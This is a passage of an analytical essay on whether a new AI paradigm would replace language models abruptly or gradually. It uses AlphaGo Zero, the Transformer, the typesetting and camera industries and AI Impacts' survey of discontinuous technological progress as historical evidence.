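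The old program survived because its developers could replace the evaluation and keep the search, the testing system and the code for ordinary processors. Hybrid language models allow the same kind of replacement, one layer at a time. But a successor that learned in a completely different way might have no part that a language-model company could insert into its existing product.

### Go: dropping the human games

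DeepMind's Go programs are a better test of whether inherited human knowledge helps or hinders. The first AlphaGo learned to imitate moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. It won 494 of 495 games against earlier Go programs. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (October 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. The table gives the ratings from that paper.

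| Program | First known for | Human games in training | Chips used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Match in October 2015 | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Match in March 2016 | Yes | 48 Google TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Online games ending in January 2017 | Yes | 4 Google TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Paper in October 2017 | No | 4 Google TPUs | 5,185 |

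AlphaGo Zero outperformed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The version in the table trained for 40 days and beat Master by 89 games to 11.

It learned by repeating three steps:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each move a probability $p$ and predicts the winner with a number $v$.
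2. A search uses these guesses to explore what could happen next, and arrives at better move probabilities, $\pi$.
3. After the game, training pushes $p$ towards $\pi$, and $v$ towards the real result $z$.

Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible moves. This is a kind of distillation in which the teacher is the student plus a search. The teacher gets better whenever the student does, so there is no fixed ceiling like the one a successor would meet when it copied a finished language model.

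DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It was always better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human professionals' moves, and at first it also played better, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. This supports Sutton's view that human knowledge gives a learner little beyond an early advantage.

The comparison with Master supports him less. Master used nearly the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and hand-designed features, and it still became far stronger than any human player. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points may come partly from a larger network or longer training. It also did not rise above the earlier trend, since the programs that started from human games had gained 1,714 points in about 15 months and AlphaGo Zero added 327 in the next nine. The first AlphaGo, which inherited human games, was a sharper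 break with the past.

AlphaGo Zero also kept the same kind of search, the same kind of chips and many of the same engineers. It dropped the human games its predecessors had trained on, which had become the easiest part to replace because self-play could supply better games than people had ever played.

### Perfect rules and free practice

A program can simulate chess or Go exactly, because the rules define every legal move and the result of every game. Each practice game also takes little computing time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. Those games would have taken about 560 years if they had been played one after another in the physical world at an hour each. Even a thousand robots practising in parallel would have needed almost seven months.

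Most of what people want from AI is harder to practise than Go. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody has an exact simulator of a sick patient or a negotiation. A learner that practised in an imperfect simulator could become very good at exploiting the simulator's mistakes. In weather forecasting, nobody can rerun the atmosphere to get more data the way a program can play more games of Go, and the new forecasting methods relied heavily on what the old method had recorded.

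These cases suggest that the value of what a new paradigm inherits depends on how easily it can generate its own data. A successor might therefore stop needing human text within weeks in mathematics but depend on it for years in medicine or law, so the change would look sudden in mathematics and gradual in the other two. Byrnes could object that people learn new subjects without millions of practice games, and that a brain-like learner would also need far fewer. But AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero don't support that part of his forecast, because both needed enormous amounts of practice.

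### From recurrent networks to the Transformer

The best translation programs of 2016 were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and carry a summary forward. In 2014, researchers had added attention to these networks to let a translation program look back at the original sentence. In June 2017, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, which kept attention but dropped recurrence. They tested it on translated sentences from a public competition, including about 4.5 million pairs in English and German.

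The Transformer inherited no weights from earlier models, but it used existing data, an existing way of splitting words into tokens, and ordinary Nvidia P100 chips. It suited those chips better than its recurrent predecessors did, because during training it can process all the tokens in a 1,000-token text together in each layer, while a recurrent network has to go through them in 1,000 successive steps.

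The table compares results for English to German. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | BLEU | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network (2016) | 24.6 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |
| Several of these networks combined | 26.3 | $1.8\times10^{20}$ |
| Several convolutional networks combined (2017) | 26.4 | $7.7\times10^{19}$ |
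| Smaller Transformer | 27.3 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ |
| Larger Transformer | 28.4 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |

The larger Transformer trained for three and a half days on eight chips, or about 670 chip-hours. The smaller one trained for 12 hours and beat the combined recurrent networks using about 1/55 of their training computation.

The jump in translation quality was small. The record on this test had risen from 23.0 in August 2015 to 26.4 in May 2017, or about 1.9 points a year. The Transformer added 2.0 points, roughly a year of progress. Its first published version was already ahead, so there was no public period of catching up.

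The Transformer's larger effect came later. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations to train, nearly 14,000 times as many as the larger translation model. Curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to much smaller networks suggest that the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows from about 170-fold to 3,900-fold between those two scales. The 2017 translation scores showed good progress in machine translation but gave little sign that the same design would soon write essays and programs.

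Alexander and Byrnes can both cite this history in support of their views. The switch was smooth, and its large effect came only after years of scaling up. With today's data centres, a new method could have a large effect only months after the switch.

Recurrent networks remained in use after the Transformer arrived. In 2020, Google Translate used a Transformer to read the original sentence and a recurrent network to write the translation, because this combination was faster. The linear-attention layers in today's hybrid models are also recurrent, since they update a fixed-size memory at each token. An old method can return as a component when its strength, in this case handling long texts efficiently, becomes valuable again.

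### Typesetting, cameras and cash registers

Research on other industries also covers what happens to the companies, which benchmark scores leave out. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) followed the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990. Early machines cast lines of type from hot metal. The industry then went through three major changes, which *Customer preference discontinuities* (2008) lists as analogue phototypesetters, machines that drew letters with cathode-ray tubes, and laser imagesetters.

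Each change made much of the established firms' engineering knowledge obsolete. Those firms spent at least as much on the new technology as newcomers, yet their new products were technically worse. Many survived anyway because they owned what Tripsas calls specialised complementary assets, meaning things other than the invention that a company needs to profit from it.

The library of fonts was the most durable of these assets, according to a student summary of an academic paper on the website StudySmart. Printers wanted the typefaces they already used, whatever machine produced them. Factories lost their value with each change, and sales networks mattered less once offices began to buy typesetting machines. The same summary says that newcomers displaced the established firms in only one of the three changes. Linotype's fonts outlasted the industry's traditional machines. In 1985, they became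 part of desktop publishing through Adobe's PostScript software, according to the trade publication WhatTheyThink.

For a language-model company, the closest equivalents to fonts are its customers, its private data and its reinforcement learning environments. These assets could keep the company in business even if a start-up developed a better learning method. The new method would then spread through existing products, and the public might notice a better chatbot more than a change of paradigm.

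Such assets can also lead a company to choose the wrong version of a new technology. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, give several examples:

- Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989. But it wanted a digital camera that would print on its instant film, and it went bankrupt in 2001.
- Kodak built the first digital camera in 1975. In the early 1990s, it promoted a system for scanning film negatives onto compact discs, which protected its film and photo-finishing business.
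- The cash-register company NCR bought an early computer maker, then had it replace binary arithmetic with decimal, partly because binary machines frightened the sales staff.

Wu and colleagues show with a mathematical model that a company can be rational to choose a worse design because it fits the company's existing assets. Suppose the best design would earn 100, and a worse one would earn 70 by itself plus 50 from those assets. The established company will choose the worse design, which earns it 120 in total, while a newcomer without the assets will choose the better one. MiniMax followed the same reasoning in preferring sparse attention, which fits existing software, though nobody knows whether it passed over anything better.

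AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* summarises an influential 1986 paper by Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson. They distinguished "competence-enhancing" changes, which build on companies' existing skills, from "competence-destroying" ones, which make those skills obsolete. In the cement, airline and minicomputer industries, established firms usually started the competence-enhancing changes, and new firms usually started the competence-destroying ones.

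AI so far fits that pattern loosely. Alibaba, Nvidia and Moonshot build hybrid models, which use almost everything their engineers already know, while several of the most radical alternatives come from start-ups. If the pattern holds, an established laboratory would probably build a successor that resembles language models, and outsiders would probably build one that learns very differently. But the evidence comes from a few industries whose products changed over decades, and AI laboratories move staff and money between methods much faster than a cement company can rebuild its kilns.

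### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched more broadly for sudden progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in technologies from bridges to explosives. The researchers calculated how many years early each new record came. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and is rising by 2 points a year, a gain of 200 points would normally take 100 years. If an invention takes the measure to 800 after only five years, it came 95 years early.

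They called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years and large if it was worth at least a hundred. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump "robust". These were the results:

| | Substantial jumps | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

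Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps, as some events caused jumps in more than one measure. The events included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles.

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share of 12 trends in 38, or 32%, is not the chance that a typical technology will jump. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. Some of the trends also cover centuries, so a jump somewhere in their history is weak evidence about any particular decade. On average, a trend had a large and robust jump about once in a thousand years.

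The survey found no substantial jump in its AI cases. On one long-running rating list, the best chess programs made none between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition competition in 2012 and started the deep learning boom, was not a substantial jump either. It used an existing collection of over a million labelled images and ran on two graphics cards made for video games. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that drop would have taken nearly four years, though two earlier results make a very short trend.

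But a ten-year threshold is too high for AI. At the twentyfold yearly pace used in the two-line model, ten years of progress would be a ten-trillionfold rise in effective compute. The threshold would exclude Greenblatt's "huge" jump of two years, and also the 3.4 years that the first Transformer might have brought if someone had trained it at today's scale. The survey is good evidence that jumps of a century's progress are rare, but it provides little evidence about the smaller jumps that could matter most in a field this fast.

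*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) is more useful for its explanations than for its totals. One explanation is that a jump can occur when a technology has to pass a threshold before it counts at all. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that the fastest ocean liners reached a few years later. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships' speeds. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the ships, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the transatlantic record on a single day.

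The standard that language models have set could act as a similar threshold for their successor. Suppose a learner is excellent in other respects but cannot yet follow instructions in English. If it gains that ability, perhaps by learning from a language model, its other abilities will all become apparent at once. Anyone who had been measuring them could have predicted the jump, just as an engineer tracking aircraft speeds before 1919 could have predicted the new Atlantic record.
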